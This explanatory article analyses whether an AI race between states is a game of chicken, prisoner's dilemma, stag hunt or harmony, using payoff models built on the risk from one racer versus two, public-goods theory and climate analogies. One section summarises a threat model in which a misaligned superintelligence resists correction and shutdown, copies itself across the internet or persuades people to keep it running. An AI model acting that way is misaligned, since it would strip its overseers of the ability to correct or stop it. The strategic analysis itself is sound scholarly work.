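# Whether an AI catastrophe requires both rivals to race

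## The game of chicken and where it places disaster

The game of chicken is a model of conflict from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two drivers speed toward each other on a road with room for one, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses face and the other wins. If both swerve, they tie. If neither does, the cars collide and both drivers may die. Political scientists use the game to describe nuclear crises, and biologists use the same structure, called hawk–dove, to describe animals contesting a resource.

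Two states developing advanced AI can also resemble the two drivers in a game of chicken. Each can race to build the most advanced AI or hold back. In this model, disaster happens only if both race, and a state that holds back risks nothing worse than losing the contest. Several researchers reject this model because they think one reckless project could lose control of its own AI and harm everyone, including the cautious state. The disagreement is partly about engineering, but it also affects which game the two states are playing, and therefore what could persuade either of them to stop.

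### Russell's two cars

The best-known political use of the game comes from the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1959). In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, he criticized the brinkmanship of US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who thought a statesman must be able to go to the verge of war without getting into it. Russell compared this policy to a sport in which "youthful degenerates" drive fast cars at each other along a white line until one gives way. He observed that the boys risk only their own lives, while the statesmen risk those of hundreds of millions of other people.

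Russell blamed both sides. He expected the game to be played a few times without misfortune, until neither government could bear the other's jeers and together they plunged the world into destruction. In his version, the harm extends far beyond the players, but it still takes both of them to cause it.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

Game theorists record such a situation in a payoff table. Each cell holds two numbers, the first for the row player and the second for the column player, and a higher number means an outcome the player likes better. For most purposes, only the order of the numbers matters.

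| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row goes straight** | 1, −1 | −1000, −1000 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives nicknames for the four letters that stand for a player's possible payoffs. T is the "temptation" to go straight while the other swerves, R is the "reward" when both swerve, P is the "punishment" when both go straight, and S is the "sucker" payoff for swerving alone. Here T is 1, R is 0, S is −1 and P is −1000, so T > R > S > P, which is the ordering that defines chicken. In the AI version, T is the payoff for racing alone, R for both holding back, P for both racing and S for holding back alone.

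A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, because either could go straight and get 1 instead of 0. A collision is not one either, because either driver could swerve and get −1 instead of −1000. Chicken's two equilibria are the outcomes in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves.

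The game of chicken has a third equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. With these payoffs, each goes straight one time in a thousand. Against such an opponent, swerving and going straight both have an expected payoff of −0.001, so neither driver has a reason to change. They collide about once in a million meetings. A driver who finds that too risky can swerve every time, and his worst possible payoff is then −1.

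### Three neighbouring games

Chicken differs from the games around it in that each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If the rival holds back, a player prefers to race, because T is greater than R. If the rival races, the player prefers to hold back, because S is greater than P.

In the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, so racing is best whatever the rival does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such puzzles in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was studying game theory for possible use in nuclear strategy. In the story Albert Tucker later added, a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners freedom if he testifies and the other stays silent. Each does better by testifying whatever the other does, but if both testify, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) attribute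 this payoff structure to people who favour a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable humans at most cognitive tasks. They argue that these people have the payoffs wrong and that racing is not in a state's own interest.

The stag hunt, or trust dilemma, has the ordering R > T > P > S. Rousseau's hunters can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but if any one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest go hungry. Each hunter would rather have his share of the stag than a rabbit, so he stays if he expects the others to stay and leaves if he expects them to leave. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are therefore both equilibria. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) places the competition for superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work) in this class. It reasons from the racers' own premises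 that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first.

In the game of Harmony, R beats T and S beats P, so holding back is best whatever the rival does, and mutual restraint is the only equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) describes four strategic situations for two states. In the one that resembles Harmony, the states consider catastrophe so bad that racing offers them no meaningful gain.

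The political scientist Glenn Snyder compared the first two of these games in a 1971 article, "'Prisoner's Dilemma' and 'Chicken' Models in International Politics". Both games rank T first and R second, and they differ only in the order of the last two outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state's worst outcome is to be the only one that yields, so it stands firm against a rival that stands firm. In chicken, the worst outcome is the clash itself, so a state gives way if it believes its rival will not. An observer who sees only that two governments refuse to budge therefore cannot tell which game they are in.

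Snyder and his colleague Paul Diesing pursued the subject in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), which tested several theories and models on sixteen crises, including the Bosnian crisis of 1908 and the nuclear alert during the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, referred readers to that book for an account of crisis bargaining in terms of payoffs.

### What the collision story takes for granted

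In the drivers' case, S ranks above P because a head-on collision needs two cars in the same lane. Either driver can therefore prevent the crash by swerving, however reckless the other remains. The driver who swerves suffers only embarrassment.

For mutual racing, the ordering T > R > S > P requires only that it be the worst of the four outcomes. Holding back alone could also carry a real chance of disaster and still rank third, as long as mutual racing were worse. The assumption that a player who yields faces no danger comes from the image of two cars driving at each other. A government that thinks of AI competition this way may adopt that assumption without examining it. Whether it holds for AI is an empirical question that game theory can't answer.

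### One project and everyone's loss

The rival claim is that one project could, by itself, build a misaligned AI, lose control of it and cause a catastrophe. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A catastrophe here is a global and irreversible disaster, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. One step does not always lead to the next, since a system can be misaligned in some minor way and stay under control, and people might lose control of a system that then does limited damage.

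Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how that might happen in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Developers train AI systems with rewards that stand in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Training also shows developers what a system does but little about why, so a system that behaves well in training may behave quite differently in use. More power and resources would help it achieve whatever aims it had acquired, and a shutdown would defeat nearly all of them, so a superintelligent system would have reason to resist correction. They argue that it would also have the means, since it could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it running. To illustrate that this requires no malice, they quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with the builders of a hydroelectric scheme,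 who flood an anthill without bearing the ants any grudge.

Every step in that argument concerns one developer and one system. Rendall and colleagues think competition makes the outcome more likely, because it tempts each side to hurry and cut back on safety. But the argument still holds without a rival if the developer is reckless enough on its own.

The strength of the argument is uncertain because it concerns machines that nobody has built yet. Rendall and colleagues concede that none of their scenarios is inevitable. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who judged that the evidence did not justify great confidence either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it doesn't. This is a weak basis for predicting catastrophe, but a much stronger one for doubting the collision story's assumption that the risk from a single racer is exactly zero.

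### Defeat and catastrophe

When one state holds back and the other races, two quite different bad things can happen to the cautious state. The racer may succeed, keep control of what it has built and use it to dominate. Or the racer may fail to keep control, in which case its system threatens everybody. Rendall and colleagues describe the first as a passage in world politics from anarchy to hierarchy, with the winning state on top. In the second, the escaped AI might itself occupy that position. (They count war as a further danger of the race, since a state that fears being overtaken may strike first.)

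Only catastrophe harms both sides. Defeat harms one state and benefits the other, so the prospect of defeating a rival can tempt a state to race. Political language about the race tends to hide this difference. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, implies that the winner will be a country. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, made the same assumption in 2024 when it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first.

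Formal work treats a rival's victory and a disaster as separate outcomes. In a model that Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016, competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, the model includes a quantity between 0 and 1, called enmity, for how a firm compares the utility of a disaster with that of another firm winning. The model would not need this quantity if the two outcomes were the same event. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the distinction explicit, with the catastrophe from a misaligned AGI falling on winner and loser alike. *Nuclear fallacy*, an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that only the winner gets the prize. Both conclude that states may race harder, because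 a state that holds back gives up the prize and still faces the risk. That conclusion depends on how much one state's restraint lowers the total danger.

A state may dread defeat nearly as much as extinction, and its government is entitled to judge its payoffs that way. The two outcomes still differ, because a defeated state has a rival to bargain with, whereas there may be nobody left after a catastrophe.

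### Threats, assurances or neither

The order of the payoffs determines which tools a government can use to induce a rival to hold back. In chicken, the useful tool is a threat to race. If one driver visibly throws away his steering wheel, the other must choose between swerving (S) and crashing (P), so he swerves. A promise to hold back encourages the rival to race, because the rival can then choose between racing alone (T) and mutual restraint (R), and T is higher. The danger of threats is that both drivers may throw away their wheels at once and crash.

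In a stag hunt these effects are reversed. A state that convinces its rival it will hold back gives the rival a reason to do the same, since R exceeds T, while a threat to race gives the rival a reason to race. In the corresponding situation in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, the outcome depends on diplomatic trust and on how well each side signals its intentions. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, similarly proposes mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

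Neither threats nor promises work in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once, because the rival races whether it believes the threat or the promise. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for breaking an agreement or the prospect of dealing with the same rival again. A penalty that applies only to a state that races alone, and is large enough to push T below R, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where assurances can work. In harmony neither threats nor promises are needed, though a government must first recognise that it is in that game.

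Misjudging a rival's payoffs can do harm in two ways. A state that believes it is playing chicken, and announces that nothing will stop its AI programme, may push a rival that would gladly have held back into racing. If the rival does have the payoffs of chicken, a state that trusts its assurances will leave it free to race unopposed.

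## How the risk from one racer changes the payoff ordering

Whether two states are playing chicken depends largely on two probabilities. Let c1 be the probability of catastrophe when exactly one state races, and c2 the probability when both race. If catastrophe happens only when both race, like a collision in chicken, c1 is zero. Someone who worries about a single reckless project would set c1 above zero. A short calculation then gives the order of the four payoffs.

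The calculation is original to this reference. It uses expected values, which are averages of the possible results weighted by their probability. Published models of AI races in which one project can cause the catastrophe are more elaborate, but a simpler model makes it easier to see which assumptions matter.

### The four payoffs

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0 to each state, winning the race is worth 1, and losing it is worth −1. A catastrophe is worth −d to both, so if d is 9, it is nine times as bad as losing the race.

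Suppose one state races and the other holds back. With probability c1 the racer loses control of its AI, and both states get −d. Otherwise, with probability 1 − c1, the racer wins and the cautious state loses. The expected payoffs are:

- for racing alone, T = (1 − c1) − c1·d
- for holding back alone, S = −(1 − c1) − c1·d

Both formulas end in the same term, c1·d, because the cautious state bears as much of the racer's risk as the racer does. That term is zero in the drivers' game.

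If both states race, a catastrophe happens with probability c2. Otherwise each state is equally likely to win or lose, and the gains and losses average out to zero, so each state's expected payoff is P = −c2·d. If neither races, each state's payoff is R = 0, because the model leaves out every other source of danger.

The drivers' table for chicken is the special case in which c1 is 0, c2 is 1 and d is 1000, which makes the four payoffs 1, 0, −1 and −1000.

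The model makes the strong assumptions that both states are equally likely to win, agree on the probabilities, and consider catastrophe equally bad. It also assumes that each state chooses only once, between racing and holding back. Some of the results change if the rivals are unequal or hold different beliefs, as later examples show.

### Two tests

Most of the ordering never changes. R is above S and P because holding back alone and racing together both have negative payoffs if there is any risk. T is above S because winning is better than losing and the risk is the same either way. Two comparisons remain open, and each gives a condition to check.

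The temptation test asks whether racing alone beats mutual restraint, so that T > R. That requires (1 − c1) − c1·d > 0, which rearranges to

c1 < 1/(1 + d).

The yielding test asks whether holding back against a racer beats joining the race, so that S > P. That requires −(1 − c1) − c1·d > −c2·d. Moving the terms with d to one side and dividing by d gives

c2 − c1 > (1 − c1)/d.

Together the tests identify the game.

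| | Holding back against a racer beats joining | Joining a racer beats holding back |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing alone beats mutual restraint** | Chicken: T > R > S > P | Prisoner's dilemma: T > R > P > S |
| **Mutual restraint beats racing alone** | Harmony: R > T > S > P | Stag hunt: R > T > P > S |

(The stag hunt cell has one exception. If a second racer made the world much safer, T could fall below P. Both racing and both holding back would still be equilibria, so little else changes.)

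Subtracting the payoffs makes the two tests easier to read. A state that holds back always gives up 1 − c1, whatever its rival does, but the danger it removes depends on the rival. If the rival also holds back, the state's restraint removes a danger of c1·d. If the rival races, restraint removes only the danger that a second racer would have added, (c2 − c1)·d. In chicken, the danger removed is greater than 1 − c1 when the rival races and less than 1 − c1 when the rival holds back. Chicken therefore requires the second racer to add more danger than the first, so c2 must be more than twice c1.

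The payoff ordering also depends on d. If a government dreads defeat as much as extinction, d is 1, and the yielding test would require c2 to exceed 100%, so the government never yields to a racer. It is in a prisoner's dilemma if c1 is below 50% and a stag hunt if c1 is above. As d rises, the value of c1 at which racing alone stops being tempting falls, to 10% when d is 9 and 1% when d is 99. The yielding test also becomes easier to pass, because at d = 99 a second racer needs to add only about one percentage point of risk. A government that thinks extinction is vastly worse than defeat will therefore tend toward harmony, unless it believes that a lone racer is extremely safe or that a second racer adds almost no risk.

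### Five cases with d = 9

When d is 9, racing alone is tempting whenever c1 is below 10%. The five cases below differ only in the two probabilities.

| c1 | c2 | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1 | 0 | −1 | −4.5 | Chicken |
| 5% | 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.4 | −0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20% | −1 | 0 | −2.6 | −1.8 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 30% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.4 | −2.7 | Chicken |
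| 20% | 50% | −1 | 0 | −2.6 | −4.5 | Harmony |

In the collision story, c1 is zero and c2, the chance of catastrophe if both race, is 50%. If c2 were below 11%, joining the race would be the better choice, because the added danger would be too small to outweigh an even chance of winning. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma instead of chicken, even with c1 at zero.

When the risk is 5% whether one state races or both do, a state whose rival races gets −0.45 if it also races and −1.4 if it holds back. It races, because holding back would leave it with the same 5% risk and no chance of winning. It would also race if the rival held back, since racing alone gives it 0.5 and mutual restraint gives it 0. Both states therefore race and get −0.45 each, though both would prefer mutual restraint.

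Raising the risk to 20% in both columns removes the temptation to race when the rival holds back, because racing alone is now worth −1. A state still does better to race if its rival races, because −1.8 is better than −2.6. If c1 and c2 are equal, a state should hold back when it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above (1 − c1)/(c1·d), which is 44% here. This threshold falls as the risk rises, from about 90% at a risk of 11%, just past the point where the temptation ends, to 11% at a risk of 50%. A greater danger therefore makes restraint easier to agree on, because each side needs less trust in the other.

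*The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* (Heckathorn, 1996) describes similar shifts between games in groups whose members must decide whether to contribute to a common cause. If joint effort becomes much more productive than partial effort, T falls below R and a prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game, another name for the stag hunt. If the common good becomes valuable enough, T falls below R and P falls below S, and each member contributes without waiting for the others. Heckathorn calls this the privileged game, and it has the same payoff ordering as harmony. In both the 1996 analysis and the AI case, changing a single quantity can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a different game.

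When c1 is 5%, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma if c2 is also 5% and in chicken if c2 is 30%. Two officials could therefore agree on how dangerous one project is and still disagree about which game their country is playing. They would have to argue about how a second racer would change the risk, and there are reasons to expect either an increase or a decrease.

### What a single racer's risk rules out

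If a second racer adds no risk, so that c1 equals c2, the game can't be chicken. A state would yield only if zero exceeded (1 − c1)/d, which is positive as long as c1 is below 100%. A state that sees its rival racing faces the same chance of catastrophe whether or not it joins, and joining replaces certain defeat with an even chance of victory, so it joins. This result doesn't depend on the value of d or on how badly a state minds losing, as long as it prefers winning to losing.

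This supports the researchers who think that one reckless project is enough to cause a catastrophe. If all the danger comes from the first project, the image of two cars is wrong, and a state that yields gains no safety. But it doesn't follow that states should race, because both do best by holding back together when the risk is above 10% and d is 9.

The game can still be chicken when one racer alone poses some risk, provided a second racer adds enough. If the risk from one racer (c1) is 5%, the risk when both race (c2) must be above about 15.6%. If c1 is just below 10%, c2 must be above about 20%. The claim that one project could destroy everyone therefore does not by itself refute chicken. A critic must also argue that one racer's risk is large enough to remove the temptation to race, or that the second racer adds too little risk for yielding to be worthwhile.

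The same qualification applies to the earlier argument that shared danger makes states race harder, which fails when a state's restraint removes a risk that outweighs the prize.

### Two independent chances of failure

A natural guess about c2 is that each project has its own separate chance of failing, like two people each rolling a die. If one failure is enough for catastrophe, the world is safe only if both projects succeed, so

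c2 = 1 − (1 − c1)².

If the two projects fail independently, the second racer adds c1·(1 − c1) to the risk, slightly less than the first, because sometimes both projects would fail. For example, if c1 is 5%, c2 is 9.75%. The game is chicken only if c2 is more than twice c1, so independent failures never produce it. With d at 9, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c1 is below 10%, a stag hunt between 10% and about 11.1%, and harmony above that.

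The conclusion depends on valuing defeat at −1, as bad as winning is good. If defeat is instead no worse than mutual restraint, S is −c1·d and P is (1 − c2)/2 − c2·d, because a state that joins the race wins half the time and otherwise loses nothing, if there is no catastrophe. A state that holds back against a racer now gives up less, only an even chance of winning, while racing alone is as tempting as before. Yielding is therefore better than joining the race when c1 exceeds 1/(2d + 1), or about 5.3% when d is 9. Racing alone remains tempting until c1 reaches 10%, so the game is chicken between about 5.3% and 10%.

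If c1 is 7%, c2 is about 13.5%. When losing is worth −1, S is −1.56 and P is −1.22, so a state facing a racer also races, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When losing is worth 0, S is −0.63 and P is −0.78, so the state yields, and the game is chicken. The machines and the risks are the same in both cases, so a government that believes its rival would be a tolerable winner can be in a game of chicken where a more fearful government would not. The range in which chicken occurs narrows as losing gets worse, and it disappears when losing is about 0.82 times as bad as winning is good.

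If losing is still worth nothing and the risk is below about 2.7%, both states would rather race together than hold back together, because an even chance of the prize outweighs such a small danger. Heckathorn calls a game with that ordering, T > P > R > S, the altruist's dilemma, and notes that it poses no dilemma for self-interested players. They all defect and prefer the result. Someone who thinks AI is nearly safe and that losing the race is harmless therefore has no reason to want an agreement.

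### What a commitment to race does

A state can visibly commit itself to racing, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. Its rival can then choose only between S and P, so the yielding test determines the rival's response.

When the risk of catastrophe is 5% with one racer (c1) and 30% with two (c2), a rival facing a state committed to racing gets −1.4 if it yields and −2.7 if it races, so it yields. The committed state gets 0.5, more than it would get from mutual restraint. In Chicken, a driver is safe once the other swerves, but here both states still face a 5% risk of catastrophe after the rival yields.

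In the prisoner's dilemma with both risks at 5%, the rival gets −1.4 from holding back and −0.45 from racing, so it races. It would have raced anyway, so the commitment has no effect on a single encounter, but it rules out an enforceable agreement that would have given both sides 0. In the stag hunt with both risks at 20%, the rival gets −2.6 from holding back and −1.8 from racing, so it also races, although it would have held back if it had expected the other to do the same. The commitment therefore takes both states from 0 to −1.8, a larger loss than in the prisoner's dilemma.

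Committing to race gains nothing in a Harmony game, where each side does better by holding back whatever its rival does. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% when one side races (c1) and 50% when both do (c2), the rival holds back against a committed racer, but it would have held back anyway. The racer gets −1, whereas it would have got 0 by holding back too.

How a rival responds to a promise to hold back depends instead on the temptation test. Governments therefore need to know how much danger a second racer adds to judge whether a threat will work, and how dangerous one racer is on its own to judge whether reassurance will.

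### Weakest links and best shots

Economists studied a version of this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Freedom from a global catastrophe is a public good, meaning that everyone can enjoy it once it exists, whoever paid for it. How much people will contribute to a public good depends partly on how their contributions combine.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the weakest-link public good. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells the main example, a low-lying island called Anarchia whose inhabitants each build a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so that stretch determines how well everyone is protected. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to the original article, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, states the rule as a formula in which the amount available to all equals the smallest individual contribution. The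 opposite extreme is the best-shot good, for which only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

At one extreme, one project can cause the whole catastrophe and a second adds no risk, so c1 equals c2. Safety is then a weakest-link good, because one state's restraint protects nobody unless the other holds back too. At the other extreme is the collision story, where c1 is zero. Safety is then a best-shot good, because one driver's swerve saves both and a second swerve adds no protection. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, observe that in best-shot cases one party provides the good and the rest free ride, as happens in chicken when one driver swerves and the other goes straight.

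Weakest-link goods usually produce a game in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. Brooks reproduces a textbook table in which two people each pay 1 to contribute and each receive 2 if both do. If both contribute, each gains 1. If only one contributes, that person loses 1 and the other gets nothing. In equilibrium, both contribute, neither does, or each contributes half the time. A person should therefore contribute if the other is more likely than not to do the same.

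A state that races alone may win the race, whereas an islander who neglects the dyke only saves some work. When the prize is large enough compared with the danger, states are again tempted to race alone, and a weakest-link race becomes a prisoner's dilemma. That is why setting both risks at 5% gives a different game from setting both at 20%, although safety depends on the weakest link in both cases.

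Hirshleifer's corrected diagram also implies that when two contributors want different amounts of protection, the one who wants less sets the level for both, because anything the other builds above that level is wasted. Applied to AI, this would mean that a cautious state can't make itself safer by being more careful at home, and would have to change what the less cautious state does.

Between the extremes, Hirshleifer describes goods in which every contribution counts but smaller ones count for more. In an AI race, the second racer would then add some danger, but less than the first, as with two independent projects. Chicken requires the second racer to add more danger than the first, so no good of this kind produces chicken if winning and losing matter equally.

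Arce and Sandler found that chicken can still arise in what they call weaker-link goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but the others help a little. In one of their examples, each unit costs 2, the first unit gives everyone a benefit of 3, and a matching unit from the other party adds only 1. A party gains by contributing if the other gives nothing, since 3 is more than 2, but loses by contributing if the other has already done so, since 1 is less than 2. Each party's payoff is 3 for riding free, 2 if both contribute, 1 for contributing alone and 0 if nobody does, which is the ordering of chicken. In another example, each of the two units costs 2 and is worth exactly 2, and the pure conflict over who contributes disappears. The AI race depends on the same comparison of benefit with cost, and so on whether the first state to hold back achieves much more than the second.

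Some evidence suggests that people behave as these models predict. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had subjects contribute in sequence under different rules. Theory predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and the experiments strongly confirmed this. The subjects weren't tempted by a prize for defecting, so the result supports the weakest-link logic but is little evidence about a race for superintelligence.

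Brooks objects that the island was a poor example because a nervous inhabitant could build a dyke around his own land, including the border with his neighbour. If two people split a square island down the middle, he would have to build the length of three sides instead of two, but he would then be safe whatever the neighbour did. If the neighbour also built, using the existing wall in the middle, the two would build five sides in total, while a joint dyke around the coast takes four.

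The same objection applies to AI. If a state could protect itself from a rival's runaway system, S would rise, because a state that held back would no longer share all of the rival's risk. That could turn a prisoner's dilemma into chicken, or a stag hunt into harmony. The claim that c1 harms both states equally assumes that such protection is impossible, which is an assumption about technology.

### The comparison with climate diplomacy

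Climate change gives a closer political comparison, since a large emitter gains from its own pollution while everyone shares the harm. In *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, DeCanio and Fremstad (2013) examined all 144 games in which two players each choose between two actions and rank the four outcomes without ties. They kept the 25 games in which both countries prefer mutual abatement (cutting emissions) to mutual pollution and each country's pollution harms the other.

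Five orderings of T, R, S and P satisfy the two conditions, so two countries can have 25 pairs of orderings. Four of the orderings are chicken, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt (which they call the coordination game) and harmony. In the fifth, R > S > T > P, a country would rather abate alone than pollute alone. They use the name Harmony for the game in which both countries have this fifth ordering, and list what this reference calls harmony as No Conflict. The AI model never produces the fifth ordering, because a state in that model always prefers winning to losing at equal risk.

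DeCanio and Fremstad argue that the right game to describe climate negotiations depends on how severe the climate risk is and how governments perceive it. If a government values geopolitical advantage above everything else, even survival, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If there is a real chance of a threat to civilization, they think the coordination game fits better, because mutual abatement becomes the best result for both. The shift to a coordination game corresponds to raising c1 above 1/(1 + d), either because catastrophe is more probable or because governments take it more seriously.

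They also reject the assumption that one country's emissions are too small to matter. They argue that either the United States or China could eventually disrupt the climate by itself if it carried on as before. In 2009 the United States produced 18% of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide and China 25%. In their coordination game, a country that abates alone does worst, because it falls behind its rival for a while and then suffers the disaster as well. A state that holds back alone in the AI model faces the same two losses, but suffers defeat in some cases and catastrophe in others. The analogy is imperfect because emissions accumulate over decades and diplomats can measure them, whereas a loss of control might happen suddenly and nobody knows its probability.

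DeCanio and Fremstad suggest that the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, succeeded because countries such as the United States saw the damage as bad enough to justify cutting these chemicals whatever others did, which would make it a case of harmony. They doubt that the climate talks were also a case of harmony, because twenty years of negotiation had produced so little. The same reasoning needs care when applied to AI. Two states that keep racing are probably not in harmony if they understand the risks, but a government that underestimates c1 might race even when the true payoffs favour restraint.

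Other researchers reached similar conclusions about climate. Madani (2013), replying in the same journal, found the doubts about the prisoner's dilemma consistent with other studies of conflicts over natural resources. *Transforming Climate Dilemmas from Tragedy to Cooperation* (2021) describes how changes in the ranking of outcomes can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, or into chicken with a shared fear of catastrophe. In the AI model, the temptation test determines whether T and R switch places in the ranking, and the yielding test does the same for S and P.

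As DeCanio and Fremstad point out, a government can't work out from rankings alone how large a penalty or payment would change them. It can calculate this from the AI model, if it accepts the model's numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma with both risks at 5%, racing alone is worth 0.5, so a penalty greater than half the value of winning would make mutual restraint the better result. At a risk of 9%, racing alone is worth only 0.1, so a penalty greater than a tenth of the value of winning would be enough.

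DeCanio and Fremstad consider a very risk-averse country that follows the maxi-min rule, picking the choice whose worst result is least bad. In chicken, this rule leads both countries to hold back because S is better than P, but either could then do better by racing. In the stag hunt, the same rule leads both countries to race. With both AI risks at 20%, the worst result of holding back is −2.6 and the worst result of racing is −1.8. So a government that prepares for the worst may race out of fear, even though it would be safest if both sides held back.

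### Rivals with different payoffs

Two states may have different payoffs because they have different chances of winning. Suppose c1 is 5% and c2 is 10%, with d still at 9. Equal rivals would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and both would race. Now suppose the leader wins nine times out of ten when both race and avoid catastrophe. The leader's P rises to −0.18. Its payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma, so it races whatever the other state does. The other state's P falls to −1.62, below the −1.4 it gets by holding back while the leader races. Its payoffs are now those of chicken, so it holds back.

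DeCanio and Fremstad list this game as one of six "unhappy" ones, in which one country pollutes and the other abates. The weaker state's caution reduces the danger from 10% to 5%, but it does not restrain the stronger state. A weaker state's holding back is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one would.

States' payoff orderings may also differ because they estimate the risks differently. The list also covers these mixed cases, and the table below gives the result when each state knows the other's payoffs and chooses its best reply.

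| One state's payoffs | The other state's payoffs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Both race |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | The state with chicken payoffs yields |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony | The state with harmony payoffs holds back alone |
| Chicken | Harmony | The state with harmony payoffs holds back alone |
| Stag hunt | Harmony | Both hold back |
| Chicken | Stag hunt | No stable pair of choices |

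DeCanio and Fremstad call the last row a cycle. If both race, the state with chicken payoffs wants to stop. Once it stops, its rival wants to stop too. The state with chicken payoffs then starts racing again because its rival has stopped, and the rival follows. Neither an agreement nor a race would last without some outside penalty or reward.

A threat can backfire between two such states. Suppose one government believes that c1 is 5% and c2 is 30%. It thinks it is playing chicken, so it announces that it will race no matter what and expects its rival to yield. The rival believes that the risk is 20% whether one state races or both do. It expects −2.6 from yielding and −1.8 from racing, so it joins the race. By its own estimates, the first government now gets −2.7, when it could have had −1.4 by yielding, or 0 if both had held back.

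## AI-race models in which one project can cause the catastrophe

Several researchers have described an AI race in which one state's project can lose control of its system and harm everyone. Their accounts include a magazine essay about people on thin ice and a preprint with formulas for when a state should pause. They disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a harmony game, and none of them finds that it is a game of chicken. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether a state that holds back is certain to lose and whether a second racer's system adds any danger.

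### Thin ice and wooden horses

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, disputes the idea that AI developers are in an arms race. In a 2023 *Time* article, she described a classic arms race as one in which two rivals spend money on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but whichever stops will lose. Each side can still hope to pull ahead and win. With AI, she wrote, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so rushing can be the losing move.

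She suggested a different image, a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. One person realises that a sprint might break the ice and drown them all, but thinks Bob may sprint anyway, and less carefully. One sprinter can break the ice, and people who stood still fall in too. In the terms of the previous section, c1 is above zero and the harm reaches both sides.

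Grace leaves open which game the race is and lists several factors that would change it, including how much safety a slower pace adds, whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster, and how much the danger rises when more parties speed up. The last of these is the gap between c2 and c1, on which the yielding test depends. She concludes only that moving slowly could be each individual's best choice, which would make the race a harmony game.

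An earlier post, Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), gives a reason to expect harmony. Grace pointed out that nobody feels pressure to build a machine that harms its owner, so if superintelligence would probably destroy the world, including its maker, no economic force pushes anyone to build it. She compared this to eating sand, which people all over the world avoid without a treaty because hardly anyone would gain by it and everyone knows this. She conceded that developers might still build such a machine by mistake, or because the costs would come late and they cared more about a chance of scientific success.

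In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines rival cities each dragging a wooden horse through the gates without knowing whether it holds treasure or enemy soldiers. She argues that although companies and governments are racing, this doesn't show that the incentives reward it, just as chess champions might play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. People cite the race to justify putting others at risk and to dismiss agreements as hopeless, but both arguments work only if racing is in each side's interest.

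The horse and ice images differ in who suffers the catastrophe, which changes the game. Suppose each horse has a 20% chance of holding soldiers, who sack only the city that let them in, and that being sacked counts as −9 and losing to a rival as −1. If a rival city takes in its horse, a city that leaves its own outside expects −0.8, because the rival finds treasure 80% of the time. A city that takes in its horse as well expects about −1.6, so it does better to leave the horse outside, and the game is harmony. If the 20% risk instead falls on everyone, as on the ice, and a second racer does not increase it, the game is the previous section's stag hunt.

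Grace argues only briefly that misaligned AI is a danger, and gives no probability of her own. Her essays therefore offer reasons to doubt the arms-race model, but they don't show which game should replace it.

### A trust dilemma drawn from the case for racing

Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger comes from the decisive military advantage that advocates of racing expect. A system that could overwhelm the armies of the great powers could also overwhelm the state that built it, so losing control of it would be as harmful as possible.

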